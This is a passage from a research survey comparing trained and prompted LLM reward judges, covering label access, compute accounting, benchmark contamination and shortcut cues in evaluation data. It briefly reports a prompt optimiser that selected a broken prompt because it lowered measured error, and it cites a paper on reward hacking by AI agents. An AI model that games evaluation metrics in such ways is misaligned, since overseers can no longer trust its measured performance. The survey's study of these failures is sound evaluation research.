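The 51.9% was the best score among six versions that Wahi tried on the same 54 directories. The original prompt scored 46.3%, a difference of three directories. If all six versions were equally good and their errors correlated at 0.8, the best would still beat the average by about 3.8 points by chance. The actual gap was 5.9 points. The change that produced the best score, which made the judge write its reasoning before its score, also reduced the average error. It may be a real improvement, but 54 directories are too few to establish that.

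A prompt can lower the measured error even when it breaks the judge. An early version of Wahi's optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving scores in a form that the program could read. The program silently recorded a 3 every time. Because 3 was close to the typical human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser selected that prompt.

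Using separate data to edit, choose and test a prompt prevents the worst overfitting to the test set. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tuned prompts for models answering Swiss law exam questions. They used 60 questions to find mistakes, 240 to choose between versions and 2,541 for the final test. Scores on the final test rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points, as measured by the same judge that had guided the tuning. Researchers could divide the labels for a judge prompt in the same way. The prompted judge would still have used 300 target labels before the test, so a fair comparison would give a trained judge the same 300.

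### A ladder of access

The table below sorts judges by the labels their developers may use for any purpose, including choosing a checkpoint or rewording a prompt. Each row allows more than the one above it.

| Labels allowed | What a trained judge can do | What a prompted judge can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Use a label-free probe such as CCS | Fix the prompt in advance, or choose it without labels |
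| One source | Train and select on that source | Tune the prompt on the same source |
| Several sources | Select by leaving one source out | Choose the prompt that does best on the source left out |
| A few target labels | Add them to the training data, or select with them | Put them in the prompt, or tune it with them |
| Oracle | Keep the best checkpoint on the full target set | Keep the best prompt on the full target set |

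Both judges in a comparison should be allowed the same labels. A zero-shot judge can compete fairly in the "one source" setting, because its developer may leave the source labels unused. If it beats the best judge that source training can produce from the same backbone, the source labels didn't help. But if its prompt was chosen with 200 target labels, it had access to labels that a judge trained only on source data did not, and its win may show only that target labels are valuable.

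A few target labels can make a large difference. In GENIES, about six target examples among 650 were enough to change most results. When the ratings changed mid-stream, the chatbot judges of Kleinkop and colleagues at first had only source labels. Most of them recovered at the next retuning, by which time they also had some target labels.

Developers can make some improvements without labels. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a method that improves a prompt by having a language model compare the outputs of rival versions. On one question-answering dataset, the same Llama model guided the search and scored the result, which could have favoured the prompts it helped choose. Judges from other model families rescored a sample of the outputs and also preferred the new method's prompts to a rival optimiser's. This kind of feedback is less convincing for a judge's own prompt, because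 the language model's verdicts are what is being tested.

Papers don't always make clear which rung a judge is on. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for judging creative writing, set out to find an optimised prompt for each family of untrained judges to give them "the best chance" of judging accurately. This is a sensible way to avoid a weak baseline, but whether those judges still count as zero-shot depends on whether the search used labels and, if so, where the labels came from.

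For oversight, the relevant selection methods are those that use no target labels. If a researcher has already chosen the zero-shot prompt by its target score, the easiest fix is to choose the trained checkpoint the same way, score both on pairs not used for either choice, and label the result as an oracle comparison.

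## Unequal compute and model size

Two judges with access to the same labels can still use very different amounts of compute. A comparison might set an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, which reads two responses and returns a score for each, against a much larger model that writes a page of reasoning before its verdict. The larger model could win because of its size or its reasoning, even if the scalar judge's training transferred well.

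"Equal compute" can refer to any of four quantities:

- the size of the backbone and the amount of text in its pretraining
- the extra training that turns a backbone into a judge, which the developer pays for once
- the tokens a judge writes for each verdict, which can be none or several thousand
- the number of verdicts it votes over

### Counting operations

Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust the weights costs roughly twice as much as running the model. For a model with $N$ parameters,

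$$C_{\text{verdict}} \approx 2NL, \qquad C_{\text{training}} \approx 6ND$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens the judge reads and writes for one verdict and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. Both formulas ignore part of the cost of attention, which grows faster than the length of the text.

Suppose a prompt and its two responses come to 2,000 tokens. A scalar judge with 8 billion parameters needs $2 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 2{,}000$, or $3.2 \times 10^{13}$, operations to score the pair. A prompted judge with 70 billion parameters that reads the same text and writes 1,000 tokens needs $4.2 \times 10^{14}$, about 13 times as many. Most of the gap comes from model size, which multiplies the number of operations by 8.75, while the 1,000 written tokens multiply it by only 1.5.

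The same formula gives a wide range of costs for other prompted judges:

| Prompted judge | Tokens written per verdict | Votes | Cost relative to the 8B scalar judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 times |
| 8B | 8,000 | 1 | 5 times |
| 70B | 1,000 | 1 | 13 times |
| 70B | 8,000 | 1 | 44 times |
| 70B | 8,000 | 20 | 875 times |

The last row assumes that the judge rereads the responses for every vote. If it reads them once and reuses the result, the ratio falls to about 710, but the judge can't reuse the result when the order of the responses changes between votes.

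Training the scalar judge also requires compute. One pass through 100,000 such pairs takes $6 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 2 \times 10^8$, or $9.6 \times 10^{18}$, operations. Each comparison then uses $3.9 \times 10^{14}$ fewer operations than the 70B judge, so the savings offset the training compute after about 25,000 comparisons. If the developer tries 20 settings before choosing one, offsetting the training compute takes about 500,000 comparisons. If the alternative is a prompted 8B model that writes 1,000 tokens, offsetting even a single training run takes 600,000 comparisons.

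Pretraining takes far more compute than any of this. If both backbones were pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the 8B model's pretraining took $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations and the 70B model's took $6.3 \times 10^{24}$. Training the 8B judge adds about one part in 75,000 to its pretraining compute, so a few more passes through its preference data can't equalise the two sides.

Operation counts are also only a rough guide to price and speed. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another, so written tokens usually take longer and cost more. Votes can run in parallel, and Liu and colleagues, who developed DeepSeek-GRM, expect eight parallel samples to add little delay. But they concede that generative judges are much less efficient than scalar ones of the same size, which limits the use of generative judges in large reinforcement learning runs.

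### Reasoning with the weights held fixed

The cleanest evidence on reasoning comes from models that can switch it on and off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested three small Qwen 3 models this way on RewardBench, showing them every pair in both orders. It also tried other ways of spending compute on the judge. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the benchmark's four categories:

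| What the 4B judge had | Accuracy | Relative operations |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| A vote over several verdicts | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven labelled examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| A rubric for each part of the benchmark | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning added 10.5 points with less than twice the compute. The increase in compute was small because the judge used most of its operations to read the responses. On ordinary chat pairs, the compute used for writing roughly quadrupled, but the total rose by only 47%. The compute figure for the reference answers is also low, but it excludes what Claude, a much larger model, used to write them.

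The gain depended heavily on the task. Accuracy rose from 77% to 96% on the maths and coding pairs and from 60% to 79% on the difficult chat pairs, but only from 95% to 96% on the easy chat pairs. On the safety pairs, the rubric did better than reasoning, at 95% against 88%, perhaps because those pairs test whether a response follows a particular policy.

Reasoning can partly substitute for size. The 1.7B model with reasoning scored 77.9%, almost as high as the 4B model without reasoning, and used about three quarters of the compute if compute per token is proportional to parameters. But the 0.6B model stayed below 50% on the difficult chat and safety pairs even with reasoning.

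The study's absolute operation counts look unreliable. They show the same number of operations for reading in all three models, although the largest should need nearly seven times as many per token as the smallest. The ratios for a single model are still usable if the same mistake affected the counts for both reading and writing.

This test had no trained judge, but changing the reasoning setting on one model produced a ten-point gap, which is larger than many comparisons report between trained and zero-shot judges. A reasoning model's ten-point lead over a scalar judge on coding pairs is therefore weak evidence about whether the scalar judge's training transferred. Reasoning doesn't always help, though, and in one of the earlier tests it made Llama-3.1-8B, an older model without this kind of reasoning mode, less accurate when it reasoned before scoring.

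### How much compute it takes to match a trained judge

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compared trained judges with reasoning models that had no training as judges. Its first test was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to maths problems in which the judge has to find the first wrong step, if there is one. The trained judges were process reward models, which score every step of a solution in a single pass without generating any text. The reasoning models had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

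The scores are F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Solutions averaged 7.6 steps, so checking each step separately with eight votes takes about 60 calls per solution.

| Judge | Calls per solution | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, whole solution | 1 | 54.5 (7B) | 75.5 (32B) |
| Untrained, whole solution, eight votes | 8 | 60.9 (7B) | 77.8 (32B) |
| Untrained, each step separately | about 8 | 64.8 (7B) | 78.6 (32B) |
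| Untrained, each step separately, eight votes | about 60 | 73.7 (7B) | 82.8 (32B) |
| Trained | 1 | 73.5 (7B) | 78.3 (72B) |

At 7B, the trained judge leads by 19 points when each judge makes one call, but the two tie when the untrained judge makes 60. If each of those calls processes as many tokens as the trained judge's single call, the untrained judge uses about 60 times as much compute to tie. With 60 calls, the larger untrained judge beats its trained counterpart by 4.5 points. It has fewer than half as many parameters as that counterpart, so under the same assumption it uses about 27 times as much compute.

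On this benchmark, it would be accurate to say both that an untrained judge beats the best trained one and that training is worth 19 points, because the two claims apply to different compute budgets.

The choice of trained judge also matters. The study tested ten process reward models, and seven of them, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, scored below 54.5. The untrained 7B model would beat any of those seven with a single call. The two strongest trained judges came from one developer, Qwen, which suggests that the others fell well short of what training can achieve on this task.

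The study also used judges to pick the best of several answers to maths, coding and science questions. The compute budget here includes writing the answers, so a developer can use it to generate more candidates or to judge fewer candidates more carefully. The trained 72B judge picked a correct answer 50.6% of the time from 64 candidates and 48.2% of the time from eight. An untrained 32B judge that assessed each answer both as a whole and step by step reached 52.0% with only eight candidates.

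The paper treats the budgets for 64 and for eight candidates as roughly equal. Its worked example counts only the tokens that the models write, which leaves out most of a trained scalar judge's computation. The 1.4-point lead is also small. In the paper's repeat of the eight-candidate test, one reasoning judge's score has a 96% interval of 47.6% to 55.6%. A paired analysis would probably reduce this uncertainty, but the published averages alone don't establish which system was better.

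### Letting the trained judge reason and vote

Process reward models can't benefit from extra calls because they return the same scores every time, but a trained generative judge can. If the zero-shot judge in a comparison may reason for thousands of tokens, the best trained baseline is a judge that may do the same.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges of 7 to 32 billion parameters to reason before comparing two responses. Each judge first classifies the task as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a rubric and applies it to both responses, while for reasoning, it solves the problem and checks the responses against its own solution. The researchers first trained some judges on reasoning written by stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, and started others from models that already reasoned at length. They then trained all the judges with reinforcement learning, using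 the same kind of reward as DeepSeek-GRM.

The table shows average accuracy over three preference benchmarks, RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB:

| Judge | Kind | Average |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B | Trained, reasons | 81.5% |
| RM-R1, 14B | Trained, reasons | 79.6% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Trained, scalar | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | Prompted | 72.8% |

The trained reasoning judges outperform both the scalar judge and the prompted models, although GPT-4o had the best score of the five on RMB, at 73.8%, compared with 69.8% for the 32B judge. The reasoning judges don't necessarily use more compute than the scalar judge, because they are smaller. For a 2,000-token pair, the 32B judge uses fewer operations than the 70B scalar judge if it writes fewer than about 2,400 tokens.

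Some of RM-R1's training compute was used before it was trained as a judge. The 32B model in the table started from a backbone that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 examples, most of them written reasoning. A version that started from an ordinary chat model, and trained on only 8,700 written judgments before reinforcement learning, averaged 81.2%, so DeepSeek's extra data seems to have added little to the average at that size.

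Voting helps trained judges too, though reported gains can overstate how much. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-GRM score responses 32 times and added up the scores, which raised its average over four sets of benchmark results from 67.9% for one randomly sampled verdict to 71.0%. A single verdict scored 69.9% when the judge always chose the most likely next token, so a developer who already runs it that way would gain 1.1 points from 32 calls. Eight votes gave most of the benefit, reaching 70.6%.

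Filtering the samples worked better. The developers trained a second model to predict which verdicts were correct, and kept the half it rated highest. That raised the score to 72.8%. Filtering required more labels and another model, so the gain didn't come from compute alone.

Liu and colleagues also found that 32 votes from their 27-billion-parameter judge matched one verdict from a 671-billion-parameter version on RewardBench, at 88.5% and 88.4%. If the verdicts are of similar length, the 32 votes take around 23 times as many operations, because the larger model, DeepSeek-V3, uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. The smaller judge needs much less memory. The comparison isn't a clean test of size, because the larger judge had a shorter course of training, without the reinforcement learning that the smaller one received.

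More reasoning didn't improve accuracy on every task. On pairs where one response is objectively correct, mostly in maths, science and coding, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8%, rising only to 60.4% with 32 votes. A scalar judge trained on the same backbone used the least compute and was the most accurate, at 66.7%. DeepSeek-GRM's developers suggest that a generative judge needs stronger reasoning than theirs to check such responses properly.

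### The same backbone with and without training

Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of training, because the judges use different underlying models. The DeepSeek-GRM experiments come closer, since the main trained judges and one prompted judge are all versions of Gemma-2-27B.

There is a trap in the main results table, where one row is called "LLM-as-a-Judge". It looks like an untrained baseline, but the developers gave that judge the same kind of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as their own. The scores for the untrained model appear in smaller experiments:

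| Gemma-2-27B judge | Difficult chat | Checkable instructions | Errors in single responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 59.1% | 56.1% | 65.8% |
| Prompted, writes its own principles first | 64.0% | 55.8% | not reported |
| Trained scalar | 86.2% | 66.0% | 69.3% |
| Trained generative, one verdict | 78.3% | 59.8% | 72.2% |
| Trained generative, eight votes | 80.9% | 61.6% | 74.4% |

The first two columns show pairwise accuracy. The third shows the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 50% in all three.

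Both kinds of training beat both prompts on every test. The scalar judge, which writes nothing, beat the plain prompt by 27 points on difficult chat, 10 on checkable instructions and 3.5 on finding errors. Giving the prompted judge more compute might narrow these gaps, but nobody reported its score with eight votes. Voting added less than a point to the small Qwen judge's score, and it would have to add far more than that to close these gaps.

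The match isn't perfect, because the prompted judge is Google's own chat version of Gemma, while the trained judges started from the version without chat training. The trained judges also seem to have received far more development effort than the prompt. Their preference data covered chat, maths and several other kinds of task, so these results show how judges perform after broad training, which is an easier test than transfer to an unfamiliar target.

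Removing the maths preference data from DeepSeek-GRM's training lowered its accuracy on difficult chat from 78.3% to 70.4%. Both versions used the same backbone and gave a single verdict, so neither model size nor voting explains the drop. The training on maths labels apparently transferred to chat for this judge.

The main results don't clearly show that the form of the verdict matters, because the scalar judge's RewardBench scores are inconsistent. The generative judge beats the scalar judge by 69.9% to 68.6% overall. But the main table gives the scalar judge 81.7% on RewardBench, while its detailed scores average 87.1%, and a second scalar judge has the same two figures reversed. If the developers swapped the totals, the scalar judge's overall average is 70.0% and the generative judge has no lead without voting. If they swapped the detailed rows, the lead stands, and the 86.2% in the table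 above should be 86.8%.

### When compute need not match

A developer who can call a large model cheaply may not care whether a trained 8B judge would win at equal compute, because they don't have to use an 8B model. For choosing among available judges, the right constraint is the developer's budget rather than an equal number of operations.

Even then, the better choice depends on how many verdicts the developer needs. To check 1,000 pairs, the 70B judge in the worked example uses $4.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, while training and running the 8B judge takes about 23 times as many. For a million pairs, which a reinforcement learning run could easily need, the 8B judge takes a tenth as many operations as the 70B judge, including training. A developer can also mix the two. On the easy chat pairs, Qwen 3 was right both with and without reasoning 93% of the time, so *Explicit Reasoning Makes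 Better Judges* suggests judging without reasoning by default and using reasoning only for hard or safety-critical cases.

The reply doesn't help establish what training does to a backbone, because that comparison needs the same model on both sides. It also doesn't show how much a model already knows. Reasoning and voting both draw out that knowledge, so a prompted judge that uses 60 calls should be compared with a trained judge that is also allowed 60.

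## Contaminated test sets and shortcuts in the labels

Two judges with equal labels and equal compute are still unequal if contamination has let one of them meet the test before. A judge can also do well on unfamiliar items when some superficial feature gives the label away. Reward judges can gain an unearned advantage in four main ways:

- Test prompts or pairs get into the preference data. This favours the trained judge.
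- Test items get into a backbone's pretraining text. This favours whichever judge uses that backbone, often the zero-shot judge, which tends to be the newer model.
- A relative of the judge, such as another model from the same company, writes the responses or the labels. This usually favours a prompted judge from that family, though a judge trained on the family's labels can benefit too.
- A cue such as length predicts the label. This favours the trained judge while the cue holds and the zero-shot judge once it breaks.

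### Overlapping prompts in the Skywork data

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two scalar judges on about 80,000 public preference pairs. The larger one, with 27 billion parameters, ranked first on RewardBench with 93.8%, about seven points ahead of a prompted GPT-4o. RewardBench's maintainers then told the team that roughly 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

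The overlap may have arisen without anyone copying the test. The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated with Llama 3.1 405B. In this method, researchers give a chat model the opening of a conversation with no request in it, and the model generates a user's request and then an answer. The maintainers suspected that Llama had been trained on some of the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them.

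The team searched for long runs of words that appeared in both places, deleted the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra, and retrained both judges.

| | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts that match RewardBench | 5,402 | 445 |
| RewardBench prompts with a match in the training data | 673 | 460 |
| RewardBench score, 8B judge | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| RewardBench score, 27B judge | 93.8% | 94.3% |

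Both scores rose, although genuine contamination should have inflated the first version's scores. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the deleted pairs expressed preferences that conflict with RewardBench's labels. That is plausible, because the known overlap was in the prompts. Llama wrote its own responses to those prompts, and another reward model labelled them. A judge can't tell which of two different responses is better just from knowing the prompt.

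Another result in the paper supports this. Preference 700K, a larger public dataset, has 15,349 prompts that match RewardBench, almost three times as many as the original Skywork data. The same 27B backbone scored only 88.1% after training on Preference 700K. The datasets differ in many other ways, but overlapping prompts don't guarantee a high score.

The rise after cleaning is still weak evidence that the overlap was harmless. The team used held-out data to decide when to stop training in the second run but doesn't mention doing so for the first. The gains are also small. If the two versions of a judge disagreed on 5% of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±0.8 points, which is larger than either gain. The 27B judge also lost 1.5 points on difficult chat. The cleaned data still matched 460 test prompts, although the team reports that deleting every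 match gave almost identical scores.

Deleting prompts also can't undo choices that developers made by looking at the benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on reward hacking by AI agents, treats repeated queries to the same test set as a separate kind of leak, because no test item has to enter the training data. The Skywork team used RewardBench to score judges trained on several versions of its data. A more heavily filtered version brought the 27B judge to 96.3%, and adding 20,000 carefully selected pairs brought it to 96.8%. The team didn't release those judges, partly because it couldn't tell whether the scores reflected overfitting. Tuning to the benchmark could therefore account for some of the seven-point lead over GPT-4o, although literal overlap is unlikely to explain it.

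### An irrelevant instruction in JudgeBench

Outsiders couldn't run the same check on the next generation of Skywork judges because the team didn't release the data. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) looked for another way to test them. He measured the best one, an 8B scalar model trained on 40 million preference samples, at 82% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge, reasoning and coding problems. A prompted reasoning model, o3-mini-high, had scored 80.9%, and Wang doubted that a judge that gives a score without writing anything could beat it on such problems.

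JudgeBench's knowledge section takes its questions from MMLU-Pro. Each prompt ends by telling the model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in KKKKK. Wang deleted this instruction, along with the five-letter strings in the responses. The responses still gave their answers as single letters, so the correct verdicts stayed the same. He then tested five 8B Skywork judges on the section's 154 items:

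| Skywork judge | Original items | Instruction removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, second generation, 40M samples | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1, second generation | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| Qwen3, second generation | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1, first generation, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1, first generation, cleaned data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The flagship judge scored almost six points higher than its closest sibling on the original items but three points lower on the altered ones. Training on 14 million extra samples had apparently made it rely on something about this section's format that was useless elsewhere. The other four judges each lost about five points on the altered items, which suggests that the repeated letters help a little by themselves, perhaps by making the answer easier to find.

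Wang calls the test "certainly not a perfect design" and says that the flagship "possibly (but not definitively)" gained from benchmark data. A judge could come to depend on the format by training on similar prompts, without ever seeing a JudgeBench item. The set is also small, and the nine-point difference between the flagship's drop and its sibling's comes from 14 items. Wang doesn't report how many verdicts changed in each direction, which is needed to tell whether that difference exceeds chance.

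He also didn't run a zero-shot judge on the altered items. The flagship led o3-mini-high by only about one point on the whole benchmark, so its large drop on the knowledge section could easily put it behind. But o3-mini-high might lose accuracy on the altered items too.

The backbone may also have contributed. Llama 3.1 8B is about a year older than Qwen3 8B, yet after training on the same preference data it scored 10 points higher on JudgeBench and 13.4 points higher on RM-Bench. Wang suggests that part of any contamination could come from an interaction between the backbone and the preference data. If so, searching the preference data alone would miss that part.

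### Test items in pretraining

Contamination is harder to check in zero-shot judges, because developers rarely publish their pretraining data. Outsiders can sometimes find traces of that data in a model's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes tests of four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep generating text after its answer. Some models then generated other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt.

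ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and their reference solutions, and 80% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K and their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 9% and 1%. When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE fell from first to last of the four models, and its average over the 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2% to 68.6%. DeepSeek's average dropped by 1.5 points. The adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. It can also miss leaks, because a model may have memorized an item without reproducing it.

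None of the 20 benchmarks tests reward judges, so applying these results to them is an inference. Reward benchmarks borrow questions from ordinary ones, as JudgeBench does from MMLU-Pro. A judge that remembers the answer to a borrowed question can pick the correct response without following the reasoning in either one, even if the response pair never leaked. The risk depends on the test, though, and ERNIE reproduced only 0.4% of MMLU-Pro.

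Seeing test questions a few times during pretraining may also have little effect on the final model's scores. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) took a partly trained 7B model and trained it four times on every question from four benchmarks. Its accuracy on them rose by 17 points on average. After they continued training on ordinary text for 13% of the remaining run, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

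This forgetting depended partly on fresh text. When Bordt and colleagues kept training a much smaller model on the same 100 million tokens, part of the accuracy gain from contamination persisted. The gain was also greater in larger models. With the same amount of training text, four exposures to the test questions raised accuracy by 5 points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion.

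If these results carry over to judges, a leak in preference data could inflate test scores more than the same leak early in pretraining. Preference training comes last, so little further training follows to make the judge forget the leaked examples, and Skywork trained its judges on their data twice. The zero-shot judge may be contaminated too, because chat models also go through late training stages whose data is usually secret. Building both judges from the same backbone, as in GENIES, removes most of this uncertainty.

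### Judges related to the responses or the labels

Language models write many of the responses in preference benchmarks, and sometimes the labels. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) names AI-generated source data as a contamination concern for many reward benchmarks, including RewardBench and RM-Bench. A judge from the same family as the model that generated the data may have an advantage even if the test set was not in its training data.

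In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured one form of contamination. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on two sets of open-ended questions.

For a pair of judges, the preference leakage score measures how much each one favours its own student. It takes the win rate that a judge gives its student and compares it with the average of the two judges' win rates for that student:

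$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{own judge's win rate} - \text{average win rate}}{\text{average win rate}}$$

The score is an average over the two students. With Mistral 7B as the student model, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. If the average win rate was 50%, a student won about 62% of the time under its own judge and 38% under the other one.

The bias was weaker for more distantly related models. On the same students, the score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the judges and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The bias also did not appear in every pair. GPT-4o and Llama had a score of −0.1% with the Mistral students and 1.7% with students based on Qwen, perhaps because the two judges favor similar styles.

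The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers. But a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Favoring responses from related models makes a judge more accurate on pairs where people also prefer those responses and less accurate on the rest. In human-labelled pairs with one response from a model related to GPT-4, GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher when people preferred the unrelated response. Li and colleagues give no matching figure for an unrelated judge, so some of that gap may reflect other preferences. If the share of pairs in which people prefer the related response rises from 50% to 70% and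 the two error rates stay the same, GPT-4's accuracy rises by 0.2 × 17.8, or about 3.6 points, without any improvement in its judgment.

A related model that writes the labels can do more for a judge's score, because the judge and the labeller may make the same mistakes. Suppose the labeller is wrong on a share $e_L$ of pairs, the judge is wrong on a share $e_J$, and both are wrong on a share $e_{LJ}$. The judge's measured accuracy is its rate of agreement with the labels:

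$$\text{measured accuracy} = 1 - e_L - e_J + 2e_{LJ}$$

If a labeller is wrong on 10% of pairs, a judge is wrong on 20%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% of pairs and the judge agrees with 74% of the labels. A second judge with the same error rate that shares more of the labeller's mistakes, so that both are wrong on 6% of pairs, agrees with 82%. The second judge scores eight points higher even though it is no more accurate.

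ChatGPT wrote many of the GENIES datasets, and GPT-4 filtered them. Nobody seems to have measured whether this helps OpenAI's models as judges, so any advantage is inferred from results like those of Li and colleagues. It wouldn't affect the original GENIES comparison, because every judge there used LLaMA-30B. It could matter when comparing a prompted GPT model with those trained judges, although a recent GPT model might be too different from the 2023 models to benefit much.

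Trained judges can learn the same preferences. Liu and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels in Preference 700K. On a benchmark with GPT labels, a judge trained on that data might share the labeller's errors, as a prompted GPT model would.

### Fine-tuned judges that learned where the reasoning stopped

Even when a test is new to both judges, a judge can score well on it by using a shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step that caused the failure. This task differs from choosing between two responses, but the study compares fine-tuned and zero-shot judges on the same items, before and after moving a cue.

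Their main dataset has 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, with 30 steps in each. The benchmark's developers created each failure by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. In this agent's logs, the steps after that one have no written reasoning. The last step with reasoning is therefore the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs, and a rule that always picks it scores 99.7% without using what the reasoning says.

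Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small Qwen models on these labels, with two training seeds each, and tested them only on tasks not used in training. All four judges scored between 99.7% and 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then used another model to fill the empty steps with plausible reasoning about the task. This left the error in the same place, but the log now contained reasoning through to the end.

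| Judge | Original logs | Reasoning continued to the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 58.8% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, zero-shot | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3, 8B (two seeds) | about 100% | about 64% and 69% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, 1.5B (two seeds) | about 100% | about 2% and 1% |

The fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, while the zero-shot judges lost at most 9. Qwen3 8B lost only 4.5 points before fine-tuning, so the extra text alone explains little of this. GPT-4.1 trails the fine-tuned 1.5B judge by 41 points or leads it by more than 50, depending on the logs.

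The 8B judges still beat GPT-4.1 by roughly 10 to 14 points after the change. They may have learned to recognize errors or relied on a second cue. A simple word-counting classifier that reads each step separately, and so can't compare steps, found the faulty step in all 311 original runs and lost only 9 points when the reasoning continued. Xu and Gao can't tell whether the faulty steps state their mistakes plainly or carry traces of the injected instruction.

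These results come from one agent and one way of injecting errors. On a second benchmark, Xu and Gao compared a probe on Qwen3 8B's activations with several zero-shot judges, using 108 injected failures and 55 that agents had made on their own. The probe scored highest overall, at 62.0% against 60.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It led by 14 points on the injected failures but trailed by 24 on the natural ones. If injected failures had made up less than 63% of the test instead of 66%, the zero-shot judge would have scored higher overall. The two kinds of failure also came from different domains, which may explain part of this difference.

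The same audit would work for pairwise judges. A researcher could train a simple classifier on the responses without the prompt, or only on their lengths. If it predicted most of the labels, a high score from a judge trained on similar data would be weak evidence that the judge had compared the responses with the prompt. The researcher would still have to change the cue and test the judge again, because a judge may not use every available cue.

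### Filters, detectors and fresh tests

The usual precaution is to delete any training item that shares a long run of words with the test set, as the Skywork team did. This filter misses reworded items. Wang points out that shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question, or writing "a." instead of "A)", can be enough to hide a match. Test items can also leak in through datasets that others derived from the benchmark. Outsiders can't filter most pretraining text because they don't have access to it.

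Statistical detectors work without the training data, by looking for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour, such as unusually high probabilities on test items. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on deliberately contaminated models. The best could often separate leaked questions from clean ones at first, but a short run of reinforcement learning on clean questions weakened the signal without removing the unfair gain. One contaminated model still scored five points higher than an uncontaminated version with the same later training. Many reasoning judges go through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, so a negative result from a detector would be weak evidence that such a judge is clean.

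Test sets are safer when they are newer than every model in the comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used benchmarks released no more than a month before the base model of their trained judges. That protects the trained judges, but they also ran zero-shot judges, including GPT-5, which may have later training data. GPT-5 scored highest, at 74.6% against 73.0% for the best trained judge, and the date rule can't rule out a leak as the cause of such a small gap.

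*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that even previously unpublished problems may enter training data after their release. Benchmark developers can slow this by encrypting the files, hiding the answers or adding a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets model developers find the test and filter it out if they choose to look for it.

In the long term, Wang would prefer a private test set that judges' developers never see. This would prevent most leaks, but outside researchers couldn't check the labels for errors or cues. Xu and Gao could find the missing reasoning only because they had the logs. A private set also wouldn't protect against preferences shared by a judge and a related labeller, and developers could still tune their judges to it through repeated submissions.

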